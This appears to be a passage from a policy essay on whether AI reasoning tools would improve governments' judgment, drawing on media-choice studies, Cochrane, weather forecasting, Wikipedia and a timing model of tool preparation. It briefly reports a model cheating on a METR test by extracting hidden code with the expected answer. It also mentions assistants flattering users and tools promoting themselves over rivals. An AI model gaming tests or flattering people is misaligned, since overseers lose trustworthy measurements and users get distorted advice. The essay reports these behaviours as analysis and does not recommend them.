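These changes can cancel out in the average. Suppose that 30 people in a village of 90 enjoy the news and each learns two more political facts, while the other 60 stop watching and each forgets one. The village's total knowledge stays the same. Prior thinks something like this explains why Americans' average political knowledge hardly changed while the supply of political information grew greatly. Most of the people who knew less could have afforded more news but preferred to watch something else.

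Prior's evidence is stronger for cable than for the internet. He checked his results against surveys from 1996 and 2000, which measured only roughly what people liked to watch. In those surveys, cable again widened the gap in knowledge between people who preferred news and people who preferred entertainment, but the internet did not.

A larger comparison suggests that more media choice doesn't always widen the gap in political knowledge. In *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen (2021) studied 18 established democracies between 1996 and 2015, while the share of people using the internet rose from 7% to more than 80%. They compared where voters placed their country's main parties on a left-right scale with where experts placed them. A voter who put a party at 3 when the experts put it at 5 was wrong by 2 points. The researchers then calculated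 how unequally this knowledge was distributed in each country.

Inequality in political knowledge did not rise in most countries, and it was no higher where more people used the internet. In Norway, which had the best data on political interest, the knowledge gap between interested and uninterested people did not grow steadily between 1997 and 2017. The United States was a partial exception, because its least knowledgeable fifth came to know less. But when Haugsgjerd and colleagues used factual questions instead, they found no growing gap between more and less educated Americans.

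They suggest that people can't avoid the news as easily as Prior assumed, since they come across it on social media while looking for other things. Their measure may also have missed some changes, because parties rarely move far and a voter can remember their positions from school. For the redundancy objection, the size of the gap matters less than the level of knowledge. As *Raising the floor or closing the gap?* points out, a gap can persist even if everyone learns. But in most of the 18 countries, neither the best-informed fifth nor the worst-informed fifth learned much over 20 years, even though access to information grew enormously.

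A defender of the internet could reply that people no longer need to remember facts they can look up. Someone who can't place the parties on a scale might still spend ten minutes reading about the candidates before voting, which a survey of this kind would miss. Voters may not all need to be informed, either. *Conditions for Political Accountability in a High-Choice Media Environment* (Prior, 2014) argues that news coverage can make politicians more accountable even if many citizens ignore it. This is encouraging for reasoning tools, which might improve a government's decisions by helping a few hundred officials.

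### Leaving Facebook for a month

Surveys can't easily separate the effects of a technology from the habits of the people who choose it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, solved this problem with an experiment. They asked about 2,800 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They then randomly chose some of these users to leave and checked that they did.

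The people who left Facebook knew less about the news afterwards, but their political views were also less polarised. They reported feeling better, spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone, and used the site much less after the experiment ended. Facebook had therefore made these users both better informed and more polarised. Less polarisation probably makes it easier for people who disagree to reach better decisions, though it doesn't guarantee them.

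A much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election produced a different pattern. It covered about 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users, some of whom left for six weeks. According to *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, leaving either site had almost no effect on polarisation or on whether people voted. Leaving Facebook also did not significantly change people's overall knowledge scores, but two opposite changes may have offset each other. Further analysis suggested that people who left knew less general news but were perhaps also less likely to believe false stories circulating online.

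The second experiment weakens the claim that social media polarises people within weeks. Neither experiment can show what years of social media have done to a country, because a person who leaves Facebook for a month still has friends who use it, reads newspapers that compete with it, and votes for politicians who campaign on it.

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2023) addressed the longer-term question by reviewing 496 articles in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy*. They found that people who used digital media more also tended to take part in politics more and consume more information, often in autocracies and emerging democracies. In established democracies, they more often found links with falling political trust, growing populism and polarisation. Many of the articles report only correlations, and people who already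 distrust politicians may spend more time online. Still, the difference between countries is plausible, because a website that reports what the government hides adds much more where the state controls the newspapers than where several independent newspapers already compete.

### What people added when judgment improved

Medicine, weather forecasting and Wikipedia all have a better record, and in each case people added something to the technology they already had.

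From 1971, doctors could search MEDLINE, a computer database of medical articles. A search produced a list of studies but didn't combine their findings. In 1972, researchers reported a trial in which they gave a cheap steroid to women about to give birth too early. The drug helped the babies' lungs mature, and fewer babies died. Several more trials followed, but many were too small to be convincing alone, and most obstetricians did not adopt the treatment. The benefit became clear only in 1989, when a systematic review combined the results.

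Such a review can reveal an effect that no single trial establishes. Suppose seven trials each compare 100 treated babies with 100 untreated ones, and in each trial 7 treated and 13 untreated babies die. The treatment seems to cut the death rate by 6 percentage points, but the 95% interval for a single trial runs from about −2 to 14, so the treatment might have no effect. When a reviewer combines all seven trials, the interval narrows to between 3 and 9. A doctor who found the seven articles through a database and read them one by one might reasonably conclude that every trial had failed.

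In 1979, the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane criticised his profession for not organising regular summaries of all its trials. Doctors had been able to search for trials for two decades by the time an international network named after him was founded in 1993 to produce those summaries. Its reviewers write down their method in advance, search for unpublished trials as well as published ones, judge how biased each trial might be, and update the review when new results appear. Governments and charities paid for much of the work, and many of the reviewers were volunteers. Nobody can say exactly how many better decisions followed, because there is no comparable medical profession without such reviews.

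Weather forecasters also had much more information before they had a reliable way to work out what would happen next. The telegraph let them collect observations from distant places within hours, and in 1861 Robert FitzRoy, who ran Britain's new weather office, began to publish forecasts. They were often wrong, and the government stopped them in 1866, the year after he died. Lewis Fry Richardson later tried to calculate the weather by hand from the laws of physics, and published a very inaccurate result in 1922. Researchers first succeeded in 1950, using a computer.

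That same year, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed what is now called the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. Weather services have since checked their forecasts against the actual weather every day, so they can tell whether a change to their methods helps. Governments also paid for satellites, supercomputers and the exchange of observations between countries. Forecasts have gained roughly a day of useful range each decade, so a five-day forecast becomes as good as a four-day forecast was ten years earlier.

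Much of this improvement came from general progress in computing, as a supporter of the redundancy objection would expect. But forecasters also needed observations of the weather over the Pacific, which faster computers couldn't provide, and daily scores to know which model to trust.

An accurate forecast does not guarantee a good decision. By the night of Friday 26 August 2005, American forecasters expected Hurricane Katrina to hit the coast near New Orleans. The mayor did not order everyone to leave until Sunday morning, less than a day before the storm arrived. Most people got out, but tens of thousands remained in the city.

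Wikipedia started in 2001 with software that let anyone edit a web page. Such software had existed since 1995 and could spread rumours as easily as facts. Wikipedia's volunteers added rules that articles should present disagreements fairly, rely on published sources that readers can check, and contain no original research. They tightened these rules after failures such as a 2005 hoax article, which falsely connected the American journalist John Seigenthaler with the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy and stayed online for about four months. The site then stopped unregistered users from creating articles and adopted stricter rules on writing about living people.

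Later that year, the journal *Nature* asked experts to compare 42 science articles in Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in *Britannica*, though *Britannica* disputed the method. The comparison shows that volunteers could come close to a professional encyclopaedia in subjects with good sources. It doesn't show how much the rules contributed, and articles on contested political subjects might have done worse. The rules also work less well where sources are poor, since an article can accurately cite a book that is wrong.

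None of these additions relied mainly on customers who would pay for better judgment. Taxes funded the weather services, donations funded Wikipedia, and Cochrane reviewers depended on grants and unpaid labour. Forecasters could also check their work against the next day's weather, Wikipedia editors against published sources, and Cochrane reviewers against trials. The strategic advice the official requests can't be checked against anything as good.

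### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who read a book or watch television have to do the reasoning themselves. An obstetrician in 1980 had to find the steroid trials, notice that they agreed and work out what they meant together. An AI system can attempt all of that in an afternoon, explain the result to someone with no statistical training and answer follow-up questions. Prior's entertainment fans learned little because following the news takes regular effort, whereas an assistant can supply a fact when somebody needs it. Judging AI by the record of earlier technologies may therefore be too pessimistic, since they mostly improved access to information and AI could improve accuracy too.

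AI may also do some of the work that people once had to add. In 2023, Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast beat the leading conventional model, run by a European public agency, on most of the measures DeepMind tested, and it produced a forecast in about a minute. But it had learned from nearly 40 years of weather records that the same agency had assembled. GraphCast therefore supports both sides, since machine learning outperformed decades of specialised work by physicists, but could do so because governments had paid for a clean, complete record of past weather.

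In other respects, the historical record may be too optimistic a guide to AI. Kramer had to persuade every magistrate in Europe with the same book, whereas an AI system can tailor its argument to each reader's doubts, and chat assistants already tend to flatter their users. Critics of *Malleus maleficarum* could also buy a copy and publish a reply, but nobody else can correct what an assistant tells an official in private, because nobody else sees it.

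If many people rely on the same assistant, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three finance ministries study a question independently, and each has a 70% chance of getting it right. The chance that at least two of them are right is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%, so a majority vote is more reliable than any one ministry. Now suppose all three accept the answer of one assistant that is right 75% of the time. Each ministry has become more accurate, but the majority is now right only 75% of the time. Real ministries read the same newspapers and hire from the same universities, so they are never fully independent and the loss would usually be smaller. They could avoid it by using different models or having analysts form a view before they consult the assistant.

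AI therefore differs most from earlier technologies in how it might affect beliefs, for better or worse. It differs much less in how it affects collective decisions. Even if a system reasons better than any book, the official using it still has to deal with a minister who made a promise to the banks. Similarly, New Orleans had an accurate forecast, but its mayor still had to decide when to evacuate the city.

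### Which cases are missing

These cases are a biased sample, because people remember witch trials for their harm and Cochrane and Wikipedia for their success, while deliberate efforts that failed are easier to forget. Wikipedia grew out of one such failure, Nupedia, an online encyclopaedia that put every article through a seven-step expert review. Nupedia's founders cared about accuracy at least as much as Wikipedia's volunteers did, but their rules limited it to about two dozen published articles before it closed in 2003.

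Technologies that helped people without any special effort are just as easy to overlook. When mobile phones reached the coast of Kerala, in southern India, in the late 1990s, fishermen began calling from their boats to find out which market was short of fish. Prices in different markets moved closer together and less of the catch went to waste, without anyone having to set up an institute to teach the fishermen to use the information well.

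The studies also measure different things over very different periods: city populations over a century, answers to a political quiz, and the effects of a month without Facebook. These are all indirect signs of good judgment, and researchers can't observe how Europe would have developed without the printing press. A fairer test would choose the cases by a fixed rule before anyone looked at the results. It might include every information technology that reached half the households in a country, and every large project to improve how people used one.

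A few hand-picked cases can't show how likely AI is to improve public judgment by itself. They are enough to refute the claim that wide access to information reliably makes people better informed or better governed. The cases of the merchants and the fishermen also refute the opposite claim, that a technology never helps without deliberate effort. But merchants and fishermen, unlike voters and magistrates, found out about their mistakes quickly and bore the losses themselves. A fisherman who sailed to the wrong market lost money the same morning, and a merchant who miscalculated the interest on a loan lost money within months. A magistrate who condemned someone for witchcraft never learned that he was wrong, and the person he condemned suffered the consequences.

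## Would tools that arrive just in time be too late?

Even if general progress supplies good reasoning tools, as the redundancy objection predicts, they may come too late. A fisherman who sailed to the wrong market could choose better the next morning, but a ministry that has to respond to a dangerous AI model may decide only once, and a tool that becomes usable a month later won't help with that decision.

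### A simple model of the timing

Let *C* be the date on which general models become capable enough for some function, such as advising on bank regulation. Turning that ability into a tool takes another *b* months. The ministry then needs *a* months to clear the tool, learn to use it and establish reasons to trust it. The tool is therefore usable at *C* + *b* + *a*, and the decision is made at *D*.

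Preparation is work done before *C* that shortens *b* or *a*. It matters only if the decision comes after the prepared tool is usable and before the default one is:

*C* + *b*(prepared) + *a*(prepared) ≤ *D* < *C* + *b*(default) + *a*(default)

If the decision comes sooner, both tools miss it. If it comes later, the ministry has a usable tool anyway.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Without preparation, a company takes 6 months to build the tool and the ministry takes 12 months to adopt it, so the tool is usable at month 18. A prepared team already has test questions and software it can put the new model into, so building takes 1 month. The ministry has already approved an earlier version and trained its staff, so adoption takes 6 months. The tool is then usable at month 7, so preparation helps with decisions made between months 7 and 18.

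If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(11/4), or about 6.7, in those 11 months. Models that could finish 10-hour tasks at month 7 would be replaced by models that could finish 67-hour tasks by month 18. An unprepared ministry would have to make decisions about these newer models with the methods it already had.

The model treats *C* as fixed, but preparation can sometimes bring it forward. Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding improved forecasting about as much as nine months of model progress. A ministry that would otherwise have waited for an assistant without scaffolding to become accurate enough could start about nine months sooner. *C* also differs between functions. It may already have passed for short-range forecasting, but nobody has the scores needed to tell when it will come for strategic advice.

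### How fast AI is advancing

The four-month figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It timed people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a four-hour horizon fails about half the tasks that take people four hours, so it can't be relied on for work of that length.

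The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer than four months, horizons would grow by a factor of between about 5.7 and 8.3 over the 11 months.

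Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored the model's attempts to exploit faults in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

For reasoning tools, it matters more whether the trend applies to judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included tasks that needed more judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The factor of 6.7 is therefore a better guide to the systems a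 ministry may have to respond to than to the advice the ministry will get.

AI companies' own records offer a different kind of evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data. It found that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

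That estimate is shaky. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

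OpenAI published more data, which showed less acceleration. Its version of a similar index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with an outside estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That is about 17% faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of agents working alone on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. Some of the gain may come from changes in which tasks staff gave the agents.

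Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) suggests slower progress, using the same company's data. By Naam's adjusted estimate, agents at OpenAI succeeded 80% of the time on real work tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents at Google did so on tasks of about 9 minutes. Extrapolations from METR's tests had suggested tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six leading models met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI expects of its employees.

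A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If task length doubles every four months in real work too, *C* comes 20 months later than the tests suggest, but preparation still saves 11 months. Naam thinks real-world progress is also slower, which would mean less change in those 11 months. At METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time, task length would grow about threefold in that period instead of 6.7-fold. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

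Faster AI progress can bring the decision forward without making the ministry faster. Suppose that, at the old pace, a dangerous capability would force a decision 24 months after *C*. The default tool would be ready in time, at month 18. If AI advanced twice as fast, the decision would come at month 12, when only the prepared tool would be ready. At four times the old pace, it would come at month 6, when neither tool would be ready.

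### How long institutions take

Institutions have often adopted useful things slowly. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on how long medical research takes to reach patients. Three estimates came to 17 years, although they measured different parts of the process. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, but adopted newer ones faster.

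Neither study covers AI software in ministries, so the 12 and 6 months in the example are still guesses. An official can open a chat assistant in seconds, without the clinical trials a drug has to go through. Adoption can be very quick when people find a tool useful and don't need permission to use it. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents, measured at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October.

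The ministry might therefore get the default tool much sooner than month 18. If the new ability arrives in an update to an assistant its lawyers have already approved, the official can use it the same day. This is probably the best reason to doubt the example. But access is only part of *a*, because she also needs reason to trust the tool. To see how well the updated assistant makes three-month forecasts, she has to wait three months.

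An older version's record only partly solves this. Two years of good scores for a forecaster built on last year's model don't establish how accurate it is with a new one. But the ministry can keep its questions, its scoring method and the staff who can recognize a bad answer. These make the next check faster, so a prepared ministry might need 6 months where an unprepared one needs 12.

### When a small speed-up reverses the order

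Forethought claimed in a March 2025 proposal that even a small speed-up could be crucial if it makes a protective capability available before the danger it counters. Suppose AI that can attack banks' software becomes widely available in month 10, and a tool that helps ministries choose a defence is usable in month 12. If preparation makes the tool usable three months earlier, in month 9, ministries will have it before the attacks become possible.

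This argument assumes, though, that the first months of danger matter more than later ones. In this example, the speed-up removes two months in which banks face the danger without the tool. If the tool had been due in month 30, the same speed-up would have removed three. So if every unprotected month were equally dangerous, getting the tool before the danger would be worth less than speeding up a tool that still arrived late. The order matters especially when much of the harm comes at the start, or when people make a decision then that they can't easily reverse.

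Tools that arrive just in time can be too late if the worst harm comes early or a decision can't be reversed. Attackers can use a newly discovered software flaw until companies repair it, so the first weeks may be the worst. A government may also have to decide whether to permit the release of a model's weights, the internal values that let anyone run it. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, the government can't undo the release, even if it later gets better advice.

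There is some reason to expect that, by default, dangerous AI capabilities will arrive before the reasoning tools needed to handle them. Developers can quickly test whether a program breaks into a computer, but not whether a policy for preventing attacks was wise. In April 2026, Mythos found thousands of software flaws when there were no published scores for how well any AI adviser could handle the consequences. But AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws, and that work is as easy to check as an attack. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect delays in policy advice than in technical defence.

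It also requires the builders to know roughly what is coming. A team can't plan to finish a tool two months before a capability it doesn't expect. The team can work on tools that would help with many dangers, such as one for forecasting questions about new AI models, but then it can't be sure that working faster will put a tool ahead of any particular danger that would otherwise have come first.

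### The case for waiting

Someone who expects that AI agents in 2028 could build a better policy adviser in a week has a good reason not to spend two years building one now. Forethought's 2025 proposal partly supports this reasoning. It recommends that people consider which work can wait until it can be done cheaply, so that they can concentrate on other things in the meantime.

In the model, automation drives build time, *b*, towards zero for everyone. If building is instant and adoption times don't change, the default tool is usable at month 12 and the prepared one at month 6. Preparation then helps for 6 months instead of 11. The remaining benefit comes entirely from faster adoption, so a team that had spent its whole budget on software would have gained nothing.

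If the default tool comes as an update to an approved assistant, the ministry might need only two months to adopt it. It would then be usable at month 2, well before a separate product that takes six months to adopt. Even a good specialised tool would be redundant in that case, regardless of the futility dynamics described earlier, and the ministry would do better to prepare for the update.

Waiting also leaves more choices open, because a team that builds an adviser in 2026 has to guess what officials will ask in 2028 and how they will use AI by then. But officials may have to make a decision before the cheap version is ready, and people learn what later versions need by building early ones.

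Building these tools still takes time. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Building a policy adviser would take many kinds of work, and one that agents can't do may delay the rest. But agents are improving rapidly, so someone choosing a two-year project should expect them to be much better by the end of it.

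### Computing power, trust and ground truth

Forethought's 2026 essay argues that once building is fast, three other things will hold tools back: computing power, adoption and trust, and ground truth.

Building tools quickly may still be expensive because of the cost of computing power. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. A team of ten working for 60 days would spend $1.4 million at the first rate or $13.8 million at the second. The higher figure is more than Coefficient Giving planned to give to all its grantees for forecasting and sound reasoning. The price of a given amount of AI work will probably fall, but builders may use much more of it.

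An AI company can easily afford this, which is another reason to try to influence how it allocates its computing power. Forethought suggests that smaller organisations whose incentives are closer to the public's could focus on publishing tests of the tools, which should cost less than building the tools.

When AI makes tools cheap to build, it also changes who can compete. A good tool for tracking misinformation currently needs editors and people who know the subject, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Once AI can do most of the work, anyone with enough computing power, including someone who wants to mislead people, could build a convincing rival. The ministry would then have more tools to choose from and find it harder to choose between them.

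The available ground truth limits how good the tools can become. Automated developers can test each change to a forecasting tool against known outcomes, but they have no such test for policy advice, so *C* might come much later for advice than for forecasting, however quickly AI writes software. Some of the necessary records take calendar time to collect, so starting late could delay *C* itself.

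This reply answers only part of the case for waiting. Faster programming won't do much to shorten tests or the work of persuading people who control computing power, so there are reasons to start both early. But the reply doesn't justify hand-writing software that agents will soon write better. The essay doesn't estimate any of these delays, so its claim about which ones will matter most is only a prediction, though a reasonable one.

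### The first tool people trust

An early tool can gain a lasting advantage because people trust what others already use, and more use gives it more chances to earn trust. Forethought adds that a commercial tool may praise itself and disparage its rivals when users ask which one to consult. A ministry that relied on such a tool to decide which tool to use next might never switch.

Trust lock-in can cancel the benefit of an early start. Suppose a ministry makes two similar decisions a month and gets 65% of them right without a tool. A prepared tool raises this to 75% at month 7, and a better default tool, available from month 18, would raise it to 85%. In the 11 months between, the prepared tool produces an expected 22 × 0.10 = 2.2 extra good decisions. But if the ministry is so used to the prepared tool that it adopts the better one a year late, it loses an expected 24 × 0.10 = 2.4 good decisions.

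If all the decisions matter equally, the two effects cancel out when lock-in lasts 11 months. If the most important decisions come before month 18, the early tool may be worth having even with a longer lock-in. If they come later, it may do more harm than good.

The same persistence can help when the early tool is good. If an early forecaster publishes its mistakes, officials may come to expect the same of every competitor. People may also find it easier to agree on a method before they know which side it will favour. Two governments might accept a common way of assessing AI risks today, but once its results supported restrictions on one country's companies, that country would have a reason to call it unreliable.

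Refusing to build early doesn't prevent lock-in, because some other tool will then come first. Forethought warns that people who worry about misplaced trust could make the problem worse by leaving others to build the first tool. This is a good argument for building early if another tool is about to appear, but a weaker one if a premature product would persuade ministries to rely on AI for a function that no existing system performs well.

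Auditing can reduce the danger. A government could require every tool to keep a record of its sources and versions, and could test each tool every year against rivals on questions that no developer has seen. Officials would still have habits, but the records and test results would give them evidence for changing those habits. The contract would need to let the ministry take its own questions and scores to another supplier.

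### If crunch time is long, has begun or never comes

The value of preparation depends heavily on how long crunch time lasts. The table assumes that crunch time starts at *C*, that important decisions are spread evenly through it, and that the tools become usable at months 7 and 18.

| Length of crunch time | Decisions before either tool is usable | Decisions that only preparation helps | Decisions that either tool could help |
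|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| 2 years | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| 6 years | 10% | 15% | 75% |

Preparation helps most when crunch time is of medium length. If it is very short, even the prepared tool arrives too late. If it lasts six years, ministries would have the default tool for three-quarters of the decisions, which favours waiting. But the decisions are unlikely to be spread evenly over that period. If governments settled the main rules in the first 18 months and then found them hard to change, the 15% could matter more than the 75%.

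Some people think crunch time has already begun. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from its report on Anthropic that the company had apparently crossed a "dramatic acceleration" threshold set in its own safety policy. METR is more guarded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

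Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. The magazine calls that timeline an outlier and reports that even most people who worry about such risks expect the extreme ones in a few years rather than a few months.

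Crunch time had not begun by late 2026 under Cotra's narrower definition, which requires AI to have automated most or all AI research. OpenAI still described people as central to its research, and its staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models. In the wider sense, crunch time may already have begun, with people making hasty decisions that have lasting effects.

If so, and if current models are good enough for a particular tool, *C* is effectively now. If we count from December 2026, the prepared tool in the example would be usable in July 2027 and the default one in June 2028. But the six-month adoption time applies only if the ministry has already done the groundwork. A ministry that hasn't can't make up the time by hiring programmers. It would do better to get approval for existing assistants and forecasters, agree on who will check their answers, and practise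 on a decision it has already made. A new two-year project would probably finish too late for the decisions that worry Christiano.

Crunch time may also never come, because AI progress could slow or governments could agree to slow it. Preparation would then give ministries useful tools for ordinary decisions 11 months earlier. That might justify an ordinary software budget, but not committing 30% of the people who work on existential risk. Ministries would have time to compare products and correct mistakes, and trust lock-in would be a stronger reason not to rush.

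A slowdown could also strengthen the case for deliberate work. If general models stopped improving before they could give good strategic advice, *C* would never arrive by default, and better data, tests and scaffolding might be the only way to get an adequate adviser. An agreement to pause the training of stronger models would instead delay the decision and let builders and ministries keep working with existing models, so even the default tool might be ready in time.

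Nobody can tell a ministry which of these futures to plan for. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. A ministry could avoid both problems by testing its current AI assistants on 100 old decisions over the next month, then repeating the test with every new model.
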